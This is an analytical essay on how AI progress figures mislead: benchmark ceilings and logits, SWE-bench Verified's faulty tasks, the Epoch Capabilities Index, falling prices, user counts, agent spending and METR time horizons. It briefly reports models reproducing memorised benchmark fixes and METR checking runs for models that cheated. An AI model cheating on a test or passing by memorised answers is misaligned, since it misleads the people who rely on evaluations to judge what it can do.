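Nobody can check everything. The Scholarly Kitchen quotes the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who observed that a reader would need a billion dollars' worth of equipment to verify that the antiproton exists. Copying others can also be an individual's best choice. Carol would be right 70 per cent of the time using her own evidence, but 84 per cent of the time following Ann and Bob.

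Most repeated claims are roughly right. *MyCites* describes a study of 306 citations in ecology. In 7 per cent of them, the cited article did not support the claim, and another 11 per cent were open to different readings. Google's AI summaries were correct about nine times in ten in a test that Popular Science described in 2026.

The accuracy of AI systems depends heavily on the task. Techdirt's *Tow Center Study Again Shows “AI” Sucks At Conveying Accurate News* describes a 2025 test in which researchers at Columbia University asked eight chatbots for the headline, publisher, date and web address of news articles. More than 60 per cent of the answers were wrong. Statistics may be especially difficult. The Market Research Society (MRS) published an experiment in which several AI tools answered a question about UK statistics. All the answers were in a plausible range, but few were correct.

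Errors also accumulate when people cite each other in a chain. If 7.2 per cent of citations fail to support their claim, the chance that every citation in a five-step chain is sound is only 69 per cent, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A striking growth rate may be even less reliable because of the winner's curse, the tendency of estimates that are selected for being large to be too large.

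A roughly correct growth rate is also less useful than most roughly correct facts, because its error compounds. Someone who repeats many separate facts can accept that one in ten is wrong, but a forecaster who relies on a single growth rate has no other figures to offset a mistake in it.

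## What rising and flattening benchmark scores show

A forecaster can copy a benchmark score correctly and still misjudge how fast AI is improving. No model can score below zero or above 100 per cent, so equal improvements in ability don't produce equal gains in score. Progress can look explosive near the bottom of the scale and seem to stop near the top. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models score too close to the ceiling to tell apart.

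### Steady progress on a test with a ceiling

Let x be a model's ability relative to the difficulty of a test, measured in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model solves a task, so zero logits means even odds. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the best model improves by 2 logits every year, which multiplies its odds of solving a task by 7.4. For the last column of the table, suppose also that 5 per cent of the tasks are broken, perhaps because the answer key is wrong, and that no model can pass them.

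| Year | Ability (logits) | Score on a sound test | Score with 5% broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 48% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 93% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

On the sound test, the score gains 38, 38, 10 and less than 2 points in successive years, although the pace of progress never changes. A forecaster who saw only years 1 to 3 would report a sharp slowdown. One who saw only the beginning would overestimate future growth. The score rose more than sixfold in the year before the table starts, from 1.8 per cent, and two more years at that rate would take it past 500 per cent, which is impossible on a test with a maximum of 100.

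Broken tasks create a false plateau by stopping the score at 95 per cent. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the remaining tasks need some ability that AI lacks. Converting the scores back into logits doesn't remove the plateau if she assumes the ceiling is 100 per cent. She would calculate gains of 1.7 logits in year 2, 1.0 in year 3 and 0.3 in year 4, when the true gain was 2 each year.

### The chart of AI passing human level

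One of the best-known charts of AI progress comes from Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, a paper about testing language models. It has a line for each of several popular benchmarks. Kiela and colleagues set the first score on each benchmark to −1 and the human score to 0, so each line plots

(score − human score) / (human score − first score)

Models once took decades to beat the human score on a benchmark, but by 2021 they routinely did so within a few years on newer benchmarks.

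How steep a line looks depends partly on the first model's score. If people score 90 per cent and the first model scored 50, a gain of four points moves the line a tenth of the way to human level. If the first model scored 85, the same gain moves it four-fifths of the way. Newer tests can therefore produce steeper lines without any acceleration, if models start closer to human level on them. If scores rise by 2 logits a year, a model that starts at 12 per cent takes about 2.1 years to reach 90, and one that starts at 50 per cent takes 1.1. But test designers can also make new tests so hard that models start near zero, so readers need the starting scores to know how much of the steepening is real.

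Benchmark designers also choose which people set the human score. They might use hurried paid volunteers, who get 80 per cent, or specialists, who get 95. A model improving at the same steady pace would pass the specialists about nine months after the volunteers, and either date could appear in a headline as the moment AI reached human level.

A chart of popular tests also leaves out many others. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) used a large archive of results in computer vision and language processing, and its examples include three patterns. Scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, grew continuously. Scores on UCF101, a test of recognising actions in videos, levelled off, and those on a protein benchmark stagnated and then suddenly jumped. A flat line may mean that scores are near the test's maximum, that models have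 stopped improving, or that a jump is still to come.

Kiela and colleagues warned that models with "super-human" scores still failed on simple examples and in real use, and that the criteria for human performance were narrow. They did not claim that AI had matched people at using language. They proposed continuing to collect new questions with current models involved in the process. The website Our World in Data later published its own version of the chart for general readers. Anyone who copies the chart's lines without the warning presents beating the human score on a test as reaching human level.

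### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. OpenAI chose its 500 tasks with the help of 93 software developers and released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of a test from the year before. In each task, the model gets a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its repair passes tests it can't see. The score became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

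The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first, but only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 (59.4 per cent). In 49 tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description did not. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

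The 59 per cent applies only to tasks that a model had struggled with. The audit found faults in 16 per cent of all 500 tasks. Reporting that most of SWE-bench Verified was faulty would wrongly apply the 59 per cent to the whole benchmark.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score was 83.6 per cent, and the best models had almost reached it. The rise from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months is a gain of 0.35 logits if the maximum is 100 per cent, but 1.25 logits if it is 83.6. Much of the apparent slowdown could therefore have come from the faulty tasks.

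But models could sometimes exceed that ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about the setting from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

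OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting them. It did not estimate how many points this exposure added. The faulty tasks lowered scores while the exposure raised them, so the scores could have been too high or too low overall.

Scores then rose again. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the testing company Vals AI, put Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent on 1 September 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the test because scores have saturated. A model that fails only 15 of the 500 tasks must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, unless someone had repaired them. To pass a faulty task, a model must have memorised the original fix or guess an unstated requirement. We can't treat the last 16 points as ordinary progress in repairing software.

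Changes in how people run the test have also affected the scores. On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI made major changes to the software tools it gives models, the environment they work in and the amount of text they can process. It then retested key models, and their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which gives this history, leaves the older results out of its default graph. A writer who joined the older and newer results would show a jump caused by Epoch's changes rather than by better models. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks contained errors, well below the share OpenAI found.

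Passing the hidden tests is also easier than meeting a real project's standards. METR (2026) paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review repairs that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects, which together supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The tasks were also small, with the original human fixes in METR's sample changing about 17 lines of code on average.

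### What harder coding tests showed

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. When OpenAI questioned models about the Pro tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of exposure, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. According to Morph, a company that sells coding tools, models that scored 80 to 95 per cent on SWE-bench Verified solved about 60 per cent of the Pro tasks in a standard set-up. In September 2026 the best result in a standard set-up was 61.5 per cent on the public tasks and 51.5 per cent on tasks from private commercial code.

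These results suggest that much of the rise on SWE-bench Verified was real. Models that had only memorised its answers could not have solved more than half of a harder set of mostly unseen tasks. The drop of 20 to 35 points reflects both the difficulty and the unfamiliarity of the new tasks, so it can't be used to measure memorisation.

SWE-bench Pro may soon have a similar problem with its ceiling. Morph found Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9 per cent in a list of scores from AI vendors. That is 28 points above the best standard result, but the two scores come from different models and set-ups, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

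### Linking tests to get past their ceilings

When a test saturates, forecasters can move to a harder one, but they then need a common scale for both. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it uses the same S-shaped curve as the example with logits:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how sharply the score changes with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from a large table of results.

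Researchers can link benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, but only 1 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition problems. GPT-5 scored 91 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME and 27 per cent on FrontierMath, which is much harder. A forecaster who used only GSM8K could have recorded at most eight points of further improvement after GPT-4's release in March 2023.

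The slopes explain why progress can look fast on one test and slow on another. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale, but to go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and about eleven months on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI's rates, 14 points a year since the first reasoning models and 6 for other models, are on a scale with no natural zero. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a year's progress at the faster rate is about 70 per cent of the distance between those two models. A rise from 150 to 164 looks like growth of 9 per cent, but if Epoch had set the two models at 30 and 50, the same progress would look like 28 per cent.

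The two rates also describe different periods. Epoch's list of record-setting models without reasoning runs from March 2023 to February 2025. The record rose by 0.3 points in the first year, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, and by 11 points in the second, to GPT-4.5. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so the real contrast may be smaller. Still, attributing the whole difference between the rates of 6 and 14 to reasoning would probably overstate its effect, because models without reasoning seem to have begun improving faster before reasoning models took the record for good.

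The index's main assumption is that a single number can describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the method, says this is "of course not the case". For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test that uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted, and several Claude models did worse.

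Ho and colleagues also thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models still scored near zero on them. They noted that errors in a benchmark could keep scores below 100 per cent. The formula doesn't account for this, so faulty tasks can make strong models look weaker than they are. Despite these faults, the single number predicted METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, better than most individual benchmarks could.

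On 4 November 2026 Epoch changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) described a method that produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability and each test's difficulty. Epoch's dashboard still showed the same two growth rates the next day.

The new method cannot use perfect scores directly, because a score of 100 per cent corresponds to infinitely many logits. Epoch replaces it with 99.9 per cent, which is 6.9 logits, but 99.99 per cent, which is 9.2 logits, would be as reasonable. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that this choice affects the results. Epoch limits this effect by including only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent, but it keeps those models' perfect scores.

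The rate of 14 points a year may already be too low. Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026 with 162.5 points, and at that rate the record would have reached about 168 by November. Instead, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. A forecast based on the trend would have been about five months behind. But one record is too little evidence for a new rate, especially when estimates near the top are uncertain by about three points in each direction.

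A high ECI score doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job. Epoch gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, real tasks from its office. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### The falling price of a fixed score

Researchers also use benchmarks to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper, by tracking the lowest price of achieving a fixed score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that this price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games.

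Prices fell much faster in Roodman and Bye's main example than they did on average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for $0.30 a question. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye calculate a 725-fold decline (the rounded prices give 750-fold). At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 40-fold over those 17 months. Someone who mistook the example for the trend would estimate a decline of nearly 100-fold a year. If prices instead kept falling at the average rate, that person's three-year forecast would be several hundred times too low.

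The price decline in the example is steep partly because it starts when o3 was new. Prices fall about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The rate also varies by subject, and prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games.

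The article also says that prices fell 13-fold a year "over the past five years", but the detailed measurements cover only three years, and the evidence going back to 2021 is coarser. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the rate from 2023. An economist's blog post, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), repeats the shorter period and gives the average before the 725-fold example, so readers could see that the example was unusual.

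Other ways of measuring the fall in prices give very different answers. *The Price of Progress* lists earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the prices that 86 providers listed for more than 3,000 models. Prices fell by about half in a year after adjusting for the models' quality, and by about 10 per cent without that adjustment. The price of completing a task stopped falling because reasoning models used more text per task, which cancelled out the lower price of the text. Roodman followed the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu followed prices across the market, so both results can be right, but Roodman's 13-fold fall is the wrong figure for a company to use in budgeting for AI.

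Zhu also repeated the calculation without the benchmarks that models might have seen in training. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated rate of price change changed by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. A benchmark can rank models correctly and still distort estimates of how fast they are improving, because a rate depends on how far apart the models are as well as their order.

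### Counting solved mathematics problems

Open problems in mathematics avoid the main weakness of SWE-bench Verified, because nobody can train a model on a solution that hasn't been found. Over a few months in 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) called this unprecedented in the history of science. One recent success was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November while working with the company's internal models.

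*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026. These included 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. The advance is real, but a count on a fixed list can't keep growing. About 410 problems on the list were left, and five more releases that each covered 90 of them would use them up.

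The number of problems solved per release could also fall even if AI's ability stayed the same. If each new release solved 18 per cent of the remaining problems, as the first one did, the next three counts would be 74, 61 and 50. The remaining problems may also be harder, which would lower the counts further. A forecaster can partly correct for this by reporting the share of remaining problems solved, or by using a longer list. Only 21 per cent of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, so the model did not succeed merely by disproving false conjectures.

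The choice of problems affects the result even more when the list is longer. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, so 372 results is a success rate of 9 per cent, or 6 per cent without the results that covered only special cases. OpenAI had reported 45 per cent in an earlier announcement. A success rate depends on which problems the company poses and how much computing it uses. Each October result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, whereas OpenAI had previously used as many as 10,000 agents at once, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the model had become worse at mathematics.

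## Counts of users and usage

Counts of users seem easier to understand than benchmark scores, and they can keep rising until a service has reached nearly everyone. But companies publish several counts, which can grow at very different rates over the same month or even move in opposite directions.

The table describes an invented chat service. In its second month, an advertising campaign brings in a million new people, many of whom try the service only once. Some regular users leave, the company raises its subscription price from $20 to $22, and a new model writes much longer answers. The last column shows the annual growth factor if the same change happened every month.

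| Measure | What it counts | Month 1 | Month 2 | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered users | Accounts ever opened | 10 million | 11 million | 3.1x |
| Monthly users | Accounts active at least once in the month | 4 million | 4.2 million | 1.8x |
| Weekly users | Accounts active in an average week | 2 million | 2 million | 1.0x |
| Daily users | Accounts active on an average day | 800,000 | 760,000 | 0.5x |
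| Messages | Requests that users send | 120 million | 132 million | 3.1x |
| Tokens processed | Word fragments the models read and write | 60 billion | 120 billion | 4,096x |
| Paying customers | Accounts on a paid plan | 100,000 | 115,000 | 5.4x |
| Annualised revenue | The month's revenue times 12 | $24 million | $30.4 million | 17x |

A company could truthfully announce that usage had doubled in a month even if fewer people were using the service each day. The number of registered users almost never falls, because people who leave rarely delete their accounts. Annualised revenue is a projection from one month's revenue, so it overstates what the company earns in a year if that month was unusually good.

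### The claim of 100 million users in two months

People still often say that ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, reached 100 million users in two months. The number comes from a note that analysts at the investment bank UBS published on 1 February 2023. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) described it as an estimate of monthly active users in January, based on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Similarweb also estimated an average of about 13 million visitors a day.

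Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* gives a higher underlying estimate of 123 million monthly unique visitors, 116 per cent more than in December. It also calls these visitors "monthly active users", but the two differ. A visitor might open the page and leave without asking anything, and someone who uses a phone and a laptop can count as two visitors.

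The wording grew more confident as others repeated the estimate. Gizmodo credited UBS and Similarweb but wrote that ChatGPT "reached" 100 million monthly users. *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023) said in its headline that ChatGPT "could be" the fastest-growing app in history, but its picture caption said that it "is". The think tank ITIF (2023) was more careful with the total, writing that ChatGPT had "likely" reached it, but described the 13 million daily visitors as daily users.

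Two people with knowledge of the numbers had given a reporter much lower figures at the time, saying that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day two months after its launch. The programmer Willison (2023) considered this report much more reliable than an estimate that relied on data from browser extensions. The daily figures conflict, since 13 million people can't make only five million visits in a day. The totals are harder to compare, because the report didn't define "user". If the 30 million were registered accounts, there could not have been 100 million active ones. If they were weekly users, the monthly total would have been higher, though probably not three times as high.

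OpenAI's later announcements don't show which account of January 2023 is right. The company reported 100 million weekly users about a year after the launch, which is compatible with both. ChatGPT clearly grew very fast, but the widely quoted figure for that month is an outside estimate that could be several times too high. The growth rate was also no use for forecasting, because if visitors had kept increasing by 116 per cent a month, they would have outnumbered the world's population within six months.

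### OpenAI's weekly figures

The milestones up to October 2025 come from *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (2026), by the Korean journalist 문. The growth factors are approximations calculated from the dates.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Annual growth factor since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 2.5x |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 3.3x |
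| February 2026 | 900 million | 1.4x |
| July 2026 | 1 billion (see below) | 1.3x |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 2.1x |

The July figure may not belong in the series. OpenAI announced a billion "active users" without saying whether they were active weekly or monthly, and AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that the total covered all of OpenAI's products, including the coding agent Codex. Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026) reported that internal data did show ChatGPT about to reach a billion weekly users at the end of that month.

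OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. This was a reasonable extrapolation, because weekly users had doubled every seven months between August 2024 and October 2025 and at that rate would have passed a billion in mid-December. Growth then slowed sharply, and OpenAI reached the milestone about seven months late. 문 attributes the slowdown to competition from Google and Anthropic.

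Growth then picked up again. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, gave the figure of 1.2 billion users on 2 November 2026, and IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had added 200 million users in two months. That pace is equivalent to 3x a year, compared with only about 1.5x a year over the 13 months since October 2025. A month after Fry's interview, OpenAI was still saying "over 1.2 billion", according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Growth of 3x a year would have brought the total to about 1.3 billion by then, although OpenAI may have reused the earlier number.

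The same announcement put paying users at more than 100 million. In February OpenAI had reported over 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. Paying users therefore doubled if the new total excludes business accounts, and grew by about 70 per cent if it includes them. Weekly users grew by a third over the same period.

Outsiders also don't know exactly how OpenAI defines an active user, how many people have two accounts, or how it counts people who use ChatGPT without signing in. OpenAI has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so disclosure rules for company metrics may eventually require it to explain its user counts.

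Comparisons with older services are another source of error. AFP wrote that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. Facebook announced a billion users in October 2012, eight and a half years after its 2004 launch and six years after it opened to the general public. Those were monthly users, and a billion monthly users is easier to reach than a billion weekly users, so the comparison probably understates how much faster ChatGPT grew.

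### Facebook's video viewing times

A company can get its own numbers wrong even when it has complete data. In September 2016 Facebook admitted that for two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had divided the total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, when it should have divided by everyone who played the video, including those who scrolled past sooner.

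Facebook told the advertising group Publicis that the average viewing time was probably 60 to 80 per cent too high. If the total viewing time was correct, only 56 to 63 per cent of viewers watched for at least three seconds. Advertisers who sued the company alleged an error of 150 to 900 per cent. Facebook settled for $40 million in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing.

The mistake could also have made the reported average rise when the true average had not. Suppose the true average stays at 10 seconds, but videos start playing automatically for more people, so the share who watch for at least three seconds falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The reported average rises from 12.5 to 20 seconds, an increase of 60 per cent. Publishers who saw this rise would have had a reason to invest in video, even though a larger share of people were watching for less than three seconds.

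### Growth without more people

A company with a popular product can gain AI users by adding an AI feature to it. In July 2025 Google said that AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had more than 2 billion monthly users, while its separate Gemini app had 450 million. People choose to open the app, but Google decides when to show an Overview, so it can add millions of users overnight by turning the feature on in another country.

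Token totals can rise even faster without any new users. Google said in July 2025 that it was processing 980 trillion tokens a month, up from 480 trillion about two months earlier. Its users can't have doubled in that time. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and agents repeatedly reread files and check their own work, so a single request can use far more tokens than before. By October the monthly total was 1,300 trillion, less than half of what it would have been if it had kept doubling every two months.

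Token use can grow much faster than the number of users, even within one product such as Codex. In March 2026 OpenAI said that a new model had more than tripled Codex's weekly users, to 1.6 million, while the tokens Codex processed each week had grown fivefold (Fortune, 2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. By comparison, the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

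Some of the largest growth factors come from very small starting numbers. OpenAI reports that the number of organisational Codex users who were not software developers grew 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. Among OpenAI's own staff, where use was most widespread, the number grew only 12-fold, probably because so many were already using Codex at the start.

### Why surveys of business adoption disagree

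In mid-2025 about 9 per cent of American businesses used AI, according to the US Census Bureau. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey at about the same time, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisations used it. Both figures can be right, because the Census Bureau and McKinsey asked different questions.

The Census Bureau asked businesses of every size whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write its advertisements could reasonably answer no. McKinsey surveyed roughly 2,000 people worldwide on whether their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. More than a third of the respondents worked for companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue, where some department is almost certain to use AI.

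Most of the gap between two estimates of AI adoption can arise because one survey covers firms and the other covers workers. For example, an economy might have 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 1,000 each. If 8 per cent of the small firms and 80 per cent of the large ones use AI, a survey of firms would give an adoption rate of 15 per cent. A survey asking workers whether their employer uses AI would give 74 per cent, because most of them work at large firms.

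The wording of a survey question also affects the count. In late 2025 the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they used AI in any business function, and the share that said yes rose from about 10 to about 17 per cent. Combining the old and new results into one series would make adoption appear to have grown by 70 per cent within weeks.

Between mid-2024 and mid-2025 the Census figure nearly doubled, from about 5 to 9 per cent, while McKinsey's rose by an eighth, from 78 to 88. Much of that contrast comes from the ceiling at 100 per cent. In logits, the scale used above for benchmark scores, the gains were similar, at about 0.6 and 0.7. A forecaster who kept doubling the Census figure would soon pass 100 per cent, and one who looked only at McKinsey's would think that adoption was nearly complete. Neither survey measured how much AI a business used, so a firm where one person drafts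 emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated half its work.

### Coding-agent spending that doubles every month

Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month, which implies about 4,000-fold growth in a year. The data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. In mid-August, the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 of computing a day, while the median researcher was using about $600. OpenAI counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data covered most but not all of their agent use.

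The growth was uneven. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows the median rising to about $50 a day by April and $150 by June, staying almost flat into July, then climbing to about $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The investor Tunguz gives a lower starting point of $14 a day in late March. The doubling time depends heavily on which of these points an analyst uses.

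| Window in 2026 | Median spending per day | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Late March to mid-August | $14 to $600 | 26 days |
| April to June | $50 to $150 | 38 days |
| June to July | $150 to $165 | 7 months |
| July to late August | $165 to $600 | 24 days |

These are rough readings from a chart, but even the 26-day and 38-day doubling times lead to very different forecasts, although "roughly every month" fairly describes both. Over a year, the first gives about 17,000-fold growth and the second about 800-fold. Epoch's breakpoint method can show when growth sped up, but not whether the latest stretch is a lasting trend or a single step that followed a new model.

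OpenAI also valued the tokens at API prices, the rates it charges outside customers. These include whatever profit it makes, so the dollar amounts are not what OpenAI paid. Mink pointed this out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, but Fortune (2026) referred to "computing costs" and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, to "compute bills". Epoch has used both "spending" and "use" in its titles for the finding, although a switch to a more expensive model would raise the dollar value even if researchers used no more tokens.

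The choice of price can change measured spending several-fold. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, and two colleagues ran about 100 coding agents for 30 days and used 603 billion tokens, worth $1.3 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. The same work would have cost about $300,000 in a cheaper pricing mode, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. If OpenAI's researchers all switched from the cheaper mode to the more expensive one, their measured spending would roughly quadruple without any extra work.

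Monthly doubling can't last long in any case, because the agents need chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute is growing about 3x a year. If coding agents accounted for 1 per cent of that spending in August, and their API value rises in line with their real cost, continued monthly doubling would use up the entire budget within eight months.

The growth seemed to continue into the autumn. In November Udinmwen reported that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. If that was the 90th percentile in October, spending had slightly more than tripled in two months, not far below the fourfold rise that monthly doubling would produce. A forecaster who dismissed the trend in September as a one-off jump would have forecast too little spending. But the comparison is uncertain, because "top researchers" might mean a smaller group than the top tenth.

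### What usage shows about capability

Usage matters to forecasts mainly because it can bring in revenue, which pays for chips. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. A company that can afford more chips can train larger models and run more experiments, so strong demand today may lead to more capable models later.

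User counts are only loosely related even to revenue. ChatGPT has far more users than Anthropic's Claude, but in an October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Businesses that run agents bring in much more revenue per user than people who chat for free.

Better models attract users, but so do lower prices, advertising and a place in an app that people already have. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about 1.3x a year between October 2025 and July 2026, down from 3.3x. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising over the same period, but someone who treated user numbers as a measure of capability would have concluded that AI progress had slowed sharply.

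Inside OpenAI, the opposite mistake is easier to make because usage has grown much faster than any measured result. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Tunguz noted that one agent running around the clock would account for three of those workdays. OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than usage grows, because people still choose the goals and experiments still need chips.

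Success rates are better evidence of what agents can do than usage counts are. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful attempts at tasks lasting four to eight hours. Token counts include failed attempts, and an agent that makes a mistake and starts again uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time.

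## Task length as a measure of AI ability

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon isn't capped at 100%, so it can keep growing exponentially. Its doubling time is now one of the most widely quoted growth rates in AI. Estimates for individual models can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but most attempts to refute the estimated doubling time have failed.

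### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience attempt each task as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it estimates the length.

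Each AI model then attempts every task several times, using tools that let it run code. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50 per cent. METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's passes and fails. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, and the 80% horizon is

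h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. The curve predicts these success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the model should still succeed more than a third of the time on tasks of that length. The data therefore provide little evidence about its success rate on longer tasks.

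The percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

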